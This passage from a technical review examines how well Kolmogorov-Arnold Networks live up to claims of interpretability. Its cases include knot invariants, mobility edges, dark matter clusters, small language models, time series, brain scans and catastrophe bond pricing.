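| MLP, one hidden layer of 2 | 78 | 80.85% | 80.23% |
| KAN, [17, 1, 14] | About 200 | 81.6% | 78.2% |

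Liu and colleagues later added a note to their table reporting that the Georgia Tech group had reached 80% accuracy with an MLP of only 60 parameters. They call this good news for science because many problems may need less computing than people think. The smallest network SHI-Labs lists has 78 parameters, 16 of which are constants added at the nodes, so the figure of 60 may count only the weights.

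The note greatly weakens the comparison. If an MLP needs fewer than 100 parameters, the 1,500-fold saving mostly reflects how oversized DeepMind's network was, rather than a property of KANs. Davies and colleagues had no reason to make it small, and wrote that they chose reasonable settings in advance and did not need to optimise them. The accuracy gap also nearly disappears, because the same MLP reached 81.38% when SHI-Labs retrained it.

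SHI-Labs got 81.60% from an MLP with 122 parameters by changing the random seed and training for longer. With the original seed and training limit, the same MLP reached only 77.72%. A seed chosen for its result overstates the accuracy a user could expect. But the MLP with 204 parameters kept the original seed and training limit, and it slightly outperformed the KAN.

KANs and MLPs with roughly 200 parameters are about equally accurate on this task. The main text of the conference version still compares a 200-parameter KAN with a 300,000-parameter MLP, and Liu and colleagues again say there that KANs are both more accurate and much more parameter-efficient. The most accurate network in the table is an MLP with 4,164 parameters, which nobody has tried to interpret.

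### What one hidden node can express

The [17, 1, 14] KAN is easy to interpret because it is small and additive. Its first layer applies a separate curve to each invariant and sums the results into a single number. Each of the 14 output curves then turns this number into a score for one possible signature, and the signature with the highest score is the prediction. The 17 first-layer curves therefore show how each invariant raises or lowers the total.

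Liu and colleagues could tell from the faded edges in the diagram that the signature depended mostly on $\mu_r$, and slightly on $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$. Davies and colleagues had already identified these three inputs by calculating how an MLP responds to them, so a KAN was more convenient but not necessary. The KAN result also raised the question of which input mattered most, because, according to Liu and colleagues, the earlier work had found it to be $\mu_i$. Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks on each input alone, which reached 65.0% accuracy with $\mu_r$ and 43.8% with $\mu_i$.

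But a network with a single hidden node is badly suited to the natural slope. When $\lambda$ doubles from 20 to 40 and $\mu_i$ stays at 2, the slope rises from 4 to 8 if $\mu_r=1$ but falls from −4 to −8 if $\mu_r=-1$. In the KAN, $\lambda$ has one curve, so doubling it changes the hidden total by the same amount whatever $\mu_r$ is. If the output rises with the total, this change must move the prediction in the same direction for every knot. Only an outer curve that both rises and falls could reproduce the pattern, and it would be hard to interpret.

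This may be why a KAN with shape [3, 1, 14], trained on only the three important inputs, reached 78.2%, while MLPs with as few as two hidden nodes stayed above 80% on the selected invariants. The single hidden node makes the KAN readable but prevents it from expressing the law in any simple way.

### Six formulas for the signature

Liu and colleagues then tried to get a formula from their KANs. They trained networks of several shapes to predict the signature as a number from $\lambda$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$, and had the program match each learned curve to a known function. They published the results beside the mathematicians' formula. This is probably the paper's most direct test of whether one KAN can be both accurate and readable. The last column of the table counts the fitted constants in each formula.

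| Formula | Where it came from | Test accuracy | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The mathematicians' natural slope | 83.1% | 0 |
| B | [3, 1] KAN | 62.6% | 10 |
| C | [3, 1, 1] KAN | 71.9% | 11 |
| D | [3, 2, 1] KAN | 84.0% | 22 |
| E | [3, 2, 1] KAN, refitted as a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% | 4 |
| F | One [3, 1] KAN divided by another | 77.8% | 8 |

Formula B adds a sine of $\mu_i$ to a term in $\mu_r$ and subtracts a bell-shaped curve in $\lambda$. A reader can follow each part, but the formula is less accurate than a network that used $\mu_r$ alone, which reached 65.0%. Formula C puts a similar sum inside a tangent and is about nine points more accurate than Formula B.

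Formula D is the most accurate of the six. A second hidden node lets the effect of $\lambda$ depend on $\mu_r$, and the accuracy rises to 84.0%. The KAN had learned the right function, and the formula's values match the natural slope almost perfectly ($R^2=0.997$). But the conversion produced a formula that nests a sine, a tangent, an arctangent and several bell-shaped curves inside exponentials, so a reader would be unlikely to guess from it that the signature depends on a quotient.

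A reader can look at all eight curves in the [3, 2, 1] KAN, but this doesn't help much because the two hidden totals correspond to nothing in knot theory and the relation only appears when the curves are combined. The accurate KAN was therefore unreadable, unlike the small, inaccurate ones.

Formula E is close to the right answer, which is easier to see after dividing its top and bottom by 4.76:

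$$\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{1.27\,\mu_r^2+0.74\,\mu_i^2+0.65\,\mu_i}$$

The formula has the correct numerator, but the squares in the denominator should have equal coefficients and the term $0.65\,\mu_i$ should not be there. Liu and colleagues got it by assuming that the answer was a ratio of polynomials and fitting one to a trained KAN. This assumption contributed more to the formula than the KAN's curves did. One could fit the same ratio to the output of an accurate MLP, or directly to the data.

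For formula F, they again assumed a quotient and trained one KAN for the numerator and another for the denominator. The formula leaves out $\mu_i$, although the networks had it as an input. So $\lambda$ and $\mu_r$ alone predict the signature fairly well, which the DeepMind team had not reported. The formula is about five points less accurate than the natural slope, and it is also longer.

The natural slope scores 83.1% in this table, but Davies and colleagues got 78% from a straight line fitted to it, and SHI-Labs got 73.82% by calculating the signature from it directly. The three groups presumably turned the slope into a signature in different ways or tested different knots. Because the accuracy of one formula can vary by about nine points between papers, the KAN's 3.6-point lead over DeepMind's published result means very little. Comparisons within Liu and colleagues' table are safer.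 In that table, the mathematicians' formula is shorter than all the KAN formulas and more accurate than all but one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that they "rediscovered the main results" of the DeepMind work. They recovered the important inputs and, with help, something close to the slope. The theorem also bounds the difference between the slope and twice the signature for any hyperbolic knot, and a fitted formula cannot establish such a bound.

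### Searching without a target

The DeepMind team had decided in advance to predict the signature. Liu and colleagues wanted a method that could find relations among the invariants without anyone choosing a target, so they treated all 18 quantities, including the signature, as inputs. As in their test with six variables, they trained KANs, here of shape [18, 1, 1], to tell real rows of data from shuffled ones.

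They fixed the last curve as a narrow bell centred on zero, so that the network labels a knot as real when the sum of the other curves is close to zero. Each trained network therefore amounts to an equation:

$$g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_{18}(x_{18}) \approx 0$$

Liu et al. trained 200 networks, using 100 random seeds at each of two penalty strengths, and the networks fell into three groups. One group linked the signature to $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$, as in the supervised work. Another expressed the cusp volume as a product of two translations, using three log-shaped curves. The third linked the injectivity radius to the length of a short loop in the space around the knot, another relation mathematicians already knew.

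The KAN paper gives the second relation as $V=\mu_r\lambda$ and calls it true by definition. But a parallelogram with base $\lambda$ and height $\mu_i$ has area $\lambda\mu_i$, and the cusp volume is half of that, so $\mu_r$ is presumably a mistake for $\mu_i$.

Liu and colleagues write that "we have not discovered anything new yet", and in the conference version they put "new" in quotation marks when describing the three relations. They suggest that deeper KANs might find more. The shallow shape limits the search because a sum of curves can express a product through logarithms but not the natural slope, which has a sum in its denominator. The group that linked the signature to other invariants also left out $\mu_i$. Deeper networks would remove this limit, but their curves would be harder to turn into an equation.

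### Where electrons stop moving

The physics problem concerns Anderson localization. Electrons can spread as waves throughout an orderly crystal, but disorder can trap them in one place. In some systems, electrons with energies on one side of a threshold, called the mobility edge, are trapped, while those on the other side can move. Physicists have derived exact formulas for the mobility edge in a few simplified models.

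Liu and colleagues chose three such models, all one-dimensional chains whose energy pattern never quite repeats. They calculated electron states numerically for random settings of each model and trained KANs to classify each state as trapped or free. The formula for the boundary between the two is then the condition under which the network's output favors neither class.

The paper uses an imaginary doctoral student, Alice, to show the choices that a person makes and the program does not. For the simplest model, she assumes that the boundary depends linearly on the strength $\lambda$ of the energy pattern and that the network's last function is a particular S-shaped curve. The KAN then has to learn only one curve, the value of $\lambda$ at the boundary as a function of energy, and the result matches the theory well.

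The generalized Aubry–André model has an extra setting, $\alpha$, that changes the shape of the pattern. With $E$ for the energy, the exact mobility edge is

$$\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2 = 0$$

Alice trains a KAN of shape [4, 2, 1, 1] to 98.7% accuracy, sees that nearly all the curves look straight or parabolic, and allows the program to use only those two kinds of function. The resulting formula is 99.0% accurate. Scaled so that $\lambda$ has the same coefficient as in the exact formula, it reads

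$$0.93\,\alpha E+2\lambda-2.41+0.07E^2+0.16\alpha^2+0.03E+0.04\alpha=0$$

This is the best result in either case study, because it contains all three terms of the exact formula and they are its largest. A KAN multiplies $\alpha$ and $E$ by adding and subtracting squares, and the terms in $E^2$ and $\alpha^2$ are probably left over from squares that failed to cancel. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could delete the small terms and round the coefficients, but that gives the right answer only if she rounds 2.41 to 2. The small terms also partly offset the error in the constant, so deleting them without refitting would make the formula less accurate. A physicist who already suspected that the exact formula was short could work it out from this one, but otherwise might keep all seven terms.

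The modified Aubry–André model is harder. A new parameter $p$ controls how quickly an electron's chance of jumping falls with distance, and the exact boundary is $E+e^p=\lambda\cosh p$. A [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN reached only about 75% accuracy, so Alice trained a larger one and pruned it.

| Step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| [4, 3, 1, 1] KAN | 98.4% |
| The same KAN, with every curve named automatically | 97.1% |
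| KAN pruned to [4, 2, 1, 1] | 97.7% |
| All curves straight or parabolic except those involving $p$ | 97.7% |
| Curves involving $p$ set to cosh | 96.6% |
| Curves involving $p$ set to parabolas | 95.4% |
| Exact formula | 98.6% |

In their text, Liu and colleagues give 96.9% instead of 96.6% for the cosh step. With either figure, each simplification by hand after the fourth row reduced accuracy. The error rate doubled from 2.3% in that row to 4.6% in the version with only straight lines and parabolas. Liu and colleagues call this trade-off a "knob".

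The exact formula, in the last row of the table, is more accurate and much shorter than any of the KAN's, so the problem itself does not impose this trade-off. The trade-off arises because the KAN has to build the product $\lambda\cosh p$ from curves and sums. Even after Alice had guessed that a cosh was involved, the formula had 12 fitted constants, one of them 2572.45, and looked nothing like the exact one. Liu and colleagues fairly describe each simplification as a collaboration between a person and a KAN, which also means that what Alice already believes about the physics influences the formula she ends up with.

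IAIFI, the physics and AI institute to which several of the proposers belong, overstates the result when its summary of the paper says that KANs rediscover known laws in both fields "from data alone". In the knot problem, Liu and colleagues chose the same target as the DeepMind team and had to assume a quotient to get near the slope. In the physics problems, Alice chose the last curve, the permitted functions and the cosh. Liu and colleagues also checked every formula against a known answer, which a scientist working on an open problem would not have.

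### Dark matter and later claims of discovery

Later papers have made similar claims in other sciences. The 2026 study of particle masses is one example, but the formula it targeted was already in textbooks.

A more ambitious example concerns dark matter, the invisible matter that makes up most of the mass of galaxies. In the standard theory, cold dark matter, its particles don't collide with each other. In a rival theory, self-interacting dark matter, they do, and the cross-section, in cm²/g, measures how readily they collide. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter*, trained a KAN to distinguish the two theories using images of simulated galaxy clusters.

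CKAN is a convolutional KAN. It slides small grids of learned curves across an image to detect local patterns, whereas an ordinary convolutional network uses grids of weights. Three subnetworks process maps of total mass, stars and X-rays, and the program adds their outputs. The network classifies the maps as showing no collisions, a cross-section of 0.1 or a cross-section of 1.0. The simulations and comparison networks came from *A deep-learning algorithm to disentangle self-interacting dark matter and AGN feedback models* (2024).

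| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 13,480,419 | Above 80% |
| Smaller convolutional network | 1,204,005 | Below 80% |
| CKAN | 14,208 | 80% |
| CKAN, total-mass map only | 4,736 | 77% |

CKAN came close to the large network with about 1/950 as many parameters. The knot case is a reason for caution here, because the comparison networks may have been much larger than the task required. Huang and colleagues tried CKANs of several sizes and kept the smallest that didn't lose accuracy, but their table doesn't include an ordinary convolutional network of similar size. Three of the five simulations they trained on had no collisions. If each supplied the same number of clusters, always answering "no collisions" would be right 60% of the time, so 80% is a modest score.

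CKAN also did worse than the large network when Huang and colleagues trained it on clean simulations and tested it on images with the noise a telescope would add. It performed much better when they included noise in the training.

They drew their physical conclusions from maps of how strongly CKAN's output responds to each pixel, rather than from a formula for the network, although they report that named functions closely matched all of its active nodes ($R^2$ above 0.99). Davies and colleagues used a closely related calculation on an ordinary MLP, and one could make the same maps for the large convolutional network. The interpretability in this study therefore depends little on the learned curves.

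The maps suggested that when particles collide more readily, the centre of the dark matter lies further from the centre of the cluster, and the hot core visible in X-rays is larger. Huang and colleagues say both patterns agree with existing theory. That agreement is some evidence that CKAN uses sensible features, but neither pattern is a new law.

They also estimate, from two tests on simulations held out of training, that the smallest cross-section at which one can reliably detect collisions lies between 0.1 and 0.3 cm²/g. CKAN underestimated the cross-section of clusters at 0.1, treating them as more like clusters without collisions, and overestimated it at 0.3. No simulation had a value between these two, so the estimated range is the gap between neighbouring simulation settings. The limit applies to this network, and a better one might detect collisions at lower cross-sections.

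The Mexican news site Así Sucede presented this limit as a fact about nature. It reported that the self-interacting dark matter hypothesis requires a minimum cross-section of 0.1 to 0.3 cm²/g at the scale of clusters, and described the work as a way of using AI to discover physical laws. But if real dark matter had a cross-section of 0.05 cm²/g, its particles would still collide, and CKAN would probably label its clusters as having no collisions.

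## How readable the networks are on real data and at larger scale

Unlike the formulas, knots and electron models, real data usually come without a known answer, and the networks people use on them are often much larger. A researcher who interprets a KAN in these conditions needs another way to check the interpretation.

### A language model with 884,736 curves

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Most are transformers, which alternate small MLPs, called feed-forward blocks, with layers that gather information from earlier words. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) replaced these blocks with KAN layers and then examined every curve.

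Their model had six layers and about 10 million parameters, and it represented each word as a list of 384 numbers. They trained it on 60,000 examples for a chatbot with the personality of a fish. A KAN layer that turns one list of 384 numbers into another has 384 × 384 = 147,456 edge functions, so the six layers had 884,736. Each edge function was a cubic spline on only two intervals plus the SiLU term, so six numbers determined its shape.

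Alves and Vicente reconstructed all 884,736 curves and measured how far each one was from its best-fitting straight line:

$$\text{NLS}(f)=\frac{\lVert f-f_{\text{line}}\rVert}{\lVert f\rVert}$$

By this measure, 87.8% of the curves were clearly nonlinear (a score above 0.1), and only 0.4% were inactive. The audit also covered a model trained on BabyLM (a collection of about 10 million words of transcribed speech and speech to children) and an untrained network with random coefficients.

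| | Trained on BabyLM | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly nonlinear curves | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Inactive curves | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| Variation among curves that four basic shapes explain | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Most active curves that match a simple function | 92.8% | 64.3% |

The first three rows barely depend on training, so training does not explain the high share of nonlinear curves. Alves and Vicente attribute the third row to the coarse grid. With so few grid intervals, every curve is a mixture of the same six functions, so four shapes are bound to cover nearly all the variation.

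Training did change the last row, which covers the 50 most active curves in each layer, 300 in all. Alves and Vicente compared these curves with six simple functions, such as a cubic polynomial or a tanh. The most common match was a cubic, but they caution that almost any smooth curve looks like a cubic over a short range.

They then trained the fish model with finer grids. The validation loss in the table measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on.

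| Intervals per curve | Validation loss | Variation that four shapes explain | Most active curves that match a simple function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 75% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 62% | 1% |

Alves and Vicente describe the first three losses as comparable, and conclude that the simple curves are a property of coarse grids rather than of KANs in general. But the loss at ten intervals is 29% higher than at two, while the losses of all the architectures they compared on this text were within about 0.012 of each other. Finer grids improved Liu and colleagues' small networks, but in this model they made the curves harder to describe and the predictions worse.

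### Plotting every curve and understanding the network

The audit has an advantage over anything one can do with an MLP, because the KAN's curves add up exactly to the output of their layer. Alves and Vicente also drew curves for an MLP by varying one input and holding the others at zero. These were about as nonlinear as the KAN's (a median score of 0.268 against 0.281), but they do not add up to the block's output because the MLP's inputs interact inside its hidden nodes.

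Understanding a language model would mean knowing, for example, how it chooses between "is" and "are". A plot of the curve from the 17th number to the 203rd shows only how one unnamed quantity affects another. A number's position in the list has no agreed meaning, and language models often spread a single concept over many positions. Explaining one word choice could mean following thousands of curves through six layers, as well as the parts of the transformer that gather information from earlier words, which the audit leaves out. Spending ten seconds looking at each curve in the network would take more than 100 days without a break. Alves and Vicente accept this limit, writing that claims about how the parts cause a behaviour "would require separate interventions".

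They did find one practical use for the audit, choosing which curves to delete. They ranked the curves by activity, removed the least active, and compared the increase in validation loss with the increase from removing nodes from an ordinary MLP. The table gives the results.

| Share removed | KAN, least active curves | KAN, random curves | MLP, least active nodes | MLP, random nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
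| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.591 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 0.236 |

Removing random curves from the KAN did far more damage than removing the least active ones, so activity is a good guide to which curves matter. The KAN tolerated pruning only slightly better than the MLP, though, and Alves and Vicente conclude that this tolerance is not unique to KANs. They removed single curves from the KAN but whole nodes from the MLP, so they could choose much more precisely what to remove from the KAN.

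The MLP also started from a lower loss. Removing its 30% least active nodes raised its loss to 0.283, nearly the same as the full KAN's 0.282. At that point the two models' feed-forward blocks were similar in size, with about 5.0 million parameters in the MLP and 5.3 million in the KAN.

### The KANs that did well on language

To compare accuracy, Alves and Vicente trained models of about 13.8 million parameters on BabyLM, with ten random seeds for each of four designs. The main test, BLiMP, has 59,875 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

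| Feed-forward block | Validation loss | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated MLP (SwiGLU), common in large models | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% |
| KAN variant, Chebyshev polynomials | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| KAN variant, ratios of polynomials | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Standard MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% |

The differences in loss were small but very reliable across seeds, and they did not carry over to the grammar tests. The variant with ratios of polynomials beat the standard MLP by 0.7 points on BLiMP, the only difference there that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The standard MLP scored highest on the supplement, a further set of 5,218 pairs. Every model scored at chance on a test of world knowledge. Alves and Vicente conclude that the KAN variants have no consistent advantage.

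Both KAN variants in the table keep the MLP's two weight matrices and replace its fixed nonlinearity with learned functions that groups of nodes share, rather than putting a separate curve on every connection. They are closer to the MLPs with learned splines that Yu and colleagues tested than to the KAN in the audit.

The B-spline KAN scored about 59% on a shorter version of BLiMP, where the four designs above scored near 63%. In the fish experiment, it took about twice as long as the MLP to train and to generate text. It had about 15% fewer parameters there, which may explain part of its higher loss. Still, in these language models, the KANs that performed about as well as the MLPs did not include the B-spline KAN, the one a person could inspect curve by curve.

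KANs also did worse than MLPs in larger models. At about 125 million parameters, a model with a tiny MLP on each edge in place of a spline had a perplexity of 20.96, against 16.58 for an ordinary MLP. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among, so lower is better.) At about 286 million parameters, the variant with ratios of polynomials trailed a gated MLP after the same number of training steps. These were single runs with short training, and Alves and Vicente call them stress tests that cannot settle how KANs behave at scale.

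### Reading a classifier of time series

In a network applied to a time series, the input to each first-layer curve is a measurement taken at a known time, whereas the curves in a language model take unnamed quantities as input.

Barašin, Bertalanič and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Time Series Classification*, compared KANs with MLPs at classifying time series from 117 datasets, including heart recordings and motion capture. The best KAN, an EfficientKAN with two hidden layers of 40 nodes, had an average F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the MLP and 0.85 for the best specialised program. Barašin and colleagues searched widely over settings for the KANs but took the MLP's layout from an earlier study, so the KAN's lead over the MLP may partly reflect tuning.

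The explanations came from a different KAN, trained on one dataset, SmoothSubspace. That dataset has three classes, and its series have only 15 time steps, the shortest length in the collection. The network had shape [15, 15, 15, 3] and therefore 495 curves. For series of the median length, 301 steps, the design with the best average score would have nearly 14,000 curves.

Barašin and colleagues extracted the importance of each input and the shape of some curves from this network. The thickest edges in the diagram pointed to steps 5, 10 and 12 as important. The curve they show for step 12 rises to about 300 for values between 0 and 1 and falls as low as −200 outside that range. Most series in the third class have values between 0 and 1 at this step, so Barašin and colleagues take the curve to favour that class. But the curve leads to a hidden node, and two more layers of curves separate that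 node from the class scores, so a high value there could raise or lower the score of the third class.

To check the importance ranking, Barašin and colleagues used SHAP, a standard method that works on any model and estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, averaged over combinations of the other inputs. SHAP also ranked steps 10 and 12 among the top contributors, but not step 5. They describe the two methods as complementary and say that SHAP confirms the KAN's interpretability. The support is weaker than they claim, since the methods disagree about one of the three inputs. They ran no further test to find out which ranking was right.

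Barašin and colleagues also applied SHAP to an MLP that was about as accurate on this dataset. Steps 7 and 10 were among its four most important inputs, as they were for the KAN. They judged the MLP's SHAP plot to be more scattered and harder to relate to the series. They did not try a plain additive model, which would have had 45 curves, one per time step for each class, each contributing directly to a class score.

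### Attribution on brain scans

In *Interpreting Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Neuroimaging*, Murthy, Radhakrishnan and Sinha wanted to know which parts of the brain distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease across a population. They trained KANs on 2D slices and whole volumes from 7,428 scans in three public collections. The networks classified 93.24%, 81.85% and 91.25% of the test scans correctly.

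Their method estimates how important each input is, but doesn't produce a curve or a formula. It gives each edge function a score and passes the scores through the network along every path from an input to the output. The number of paths multiplies with each extra layer, but the amount of computation grows only in proportion to depth. The method produces one map of input importance for the whole network, whereas many attribution methods explain one scan at a time. Such a map makes sense only if the same position in every scan corresponds to about the same place in the brain.

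Murthy and colleagues checked the maps in two ways, first with numerical tests called insertion, deletion and sufficiency. Tests of this kind remove the parts of the input that a map ranks highest, or keep only those parts, and measure how much the prediction changes. If the map is right, removing those parts should quickly spoil the prediction. The abstract reports "competitive or improved performance" on these tests but does not name the rival methods or models.

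The other check compared the maps with earlier medical research, and they highlighted areas already linked to the disease, among them the corpus callosum (the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain), the caudate nuclei and parts of the temporal lobe. This makes it less likely that the KAN relied on an accident of the scans, such as which machine produced them. The check cannot show that the maps are complete, and maps from an MLP could also pass it.

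### A formula for catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays investors a high return, but they lose some or all of their money if disaster losses pass a set threshold. Finding a fair price normally takes many simulations of future disasters. Seow (2026), in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, tried to get an explicit formula from a KAN instead, using simulated rather than market prices.

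Seow started with an approximate pricing formula from financial theory, so the KAN had to learn only a correction to it from five inputs: the interest rate, the frequency of disasters, the logarithm of the loss threshold, the number of coupon payments and the time to maturity. After a search over 100 settings, Seow converted the ten best networks into formulas. The table shows four of the ten, with the share of the variation in the correction ($R^2$) that each network and its formula explained on validation data.

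| Rank of the network among the ten | $R^2$ of the KAN with splines | $R^2$ of its formula |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.783 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0.773 | 0.53 |
| Ninth | 0.750 | 0.59 |
| Tenth | 0.749 | 0.00 |

The most accurate network gave a formula that explained nothing, and the best formula came from the second least accurate network. Seow chose that network and trained it again for longer. The new formula is

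$$\tilde y = -0.013x_1-0.002x_2+0.090x_3+0.031x_4-0.128x_5-17.816\,\Phi(z)+17.761$$

$$z = 9.21-0.05x_1-0.74x_2+1.72x_3+2.02x_4-2.20x_5$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_5$ are the five inputs in the order above, rescaled so that all five are zero for an average bond, and $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve from statistics that rises from 0 to 1. For an average bond, $z$ is 9.21 and $\Phi(z)$ is practically 1, so the curved part of the formula matters only for unusual bonds, such as those with a long maturity, a low threshold and few coupons. For other bonds, the correction is a weighted sum of the inputs.

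On 90,000 prices that Seow had kept aside, the formula's average error was 0.483%, compared with 0.403% for the KAN with splines and 0.378% for an ordinary neural network. All three errors are small, but on the test data the formula explained only 4.2% of the variation in the correction. Multiplying the theoretical price by one constant factor would have given a typical error in the correction only about 2% larger. Seow argues that the 4.2% figure is harmless because the correction is small. That is true of the price, but it means that most of the formula's accuracy comes from the theory Seow started with, not from the KAN. The paper does not give the error of the theoretical price alone.

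Seow checked the formula by varying one input at a time. Prices fell with higher interest rates and more frequent disasters, and rose with a higher threshold, as they should. The ordinary neural network passed the same check, so learning these directions did not require a KAN. The KAN with splines was more accurate than the formula, but its curves had small wiggles that make no economic sense. All three models correct a starting formula that already moves in the right directions, which makes the check easy to pass. Seow did not try a plain additive or linear model for the correction.

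Seow's interpretation of the $\Phi$ term is also doubtful. The paper links the term to the probability that losses stay below the threshold and lists the number of coupons as one factor in this probability. But coupons have no effect on disasters in Seow's model. The correction may well depend on the coupons, since they change how errors in the starting formula add up, but then the term is not simply a survival probability.

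### Repeated training and human readers

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, proposes five tests for any explanation of a network. The explanation should attribute behaviour to the right parts, account for most of the behaviour, stay the same when irrelevant details of training change, hold up when someone intervenes on the parts, and help people. The KAN studies above have mostly tested attribution and intervention, using SHAP, pruning and deletion, and have done much less to test stability and usefulness to people.

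To check stability, Barez and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with several random seeds and matching what each run finds. Alves and Vicente repeated their audit with three seeds, and the share of nonlinear curves varied only between 88.25% and 88.43%. An untrained network gives nearly the same share, so this agreement is little evidence that training finds the same curves each time. Testing that would require matching individual curves between runs, which is hard because two runs can store the same information at different positions in the list of 384 numbers.

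Barašin and colleagues trained their classifiers with five seeds to measure accuracy but took their explanation from a single network, and Seow used one seed throughout. Even so, the ten candidate formulas for catastrophe bonds ranged from fairly good to useless, though the networks that produced them fitted the validation data almost equally well. Liu and colleagues' six-variable test and Sovrano and colleagues' work on naming curves had already shown how much the random seed can matter.

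Barez and colleagues would test an explanation's usefulness by comparing how accurately people predict a model's output on new inputs with and without it. For the time-series KAN, one group could study the diagram and another the MLP's SHAP plot before both predicted how the networks would classify new series. Alves and Vicente, Barašin and colleagues, and Seow did not run such a test and relied on their own judgement of what was readable. The coupon term in the bond formula shows why a second reader would be useful, since two people can disagree about what the same short formula means.

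Barez and colleagues count KANs among several methods that try to make a network interpretable from the start. They call KANs an "ambitious direction" and say they can produce formulas, but add that they take more compute to train than MLPs and that nobody has convincingly demonstrated them at the scale of large language models. Alves and Vicente's largest KAN variant had 286 million parameters, still far below that scale, and their curve-by-curve audit covered only models of about 10 million parameters.
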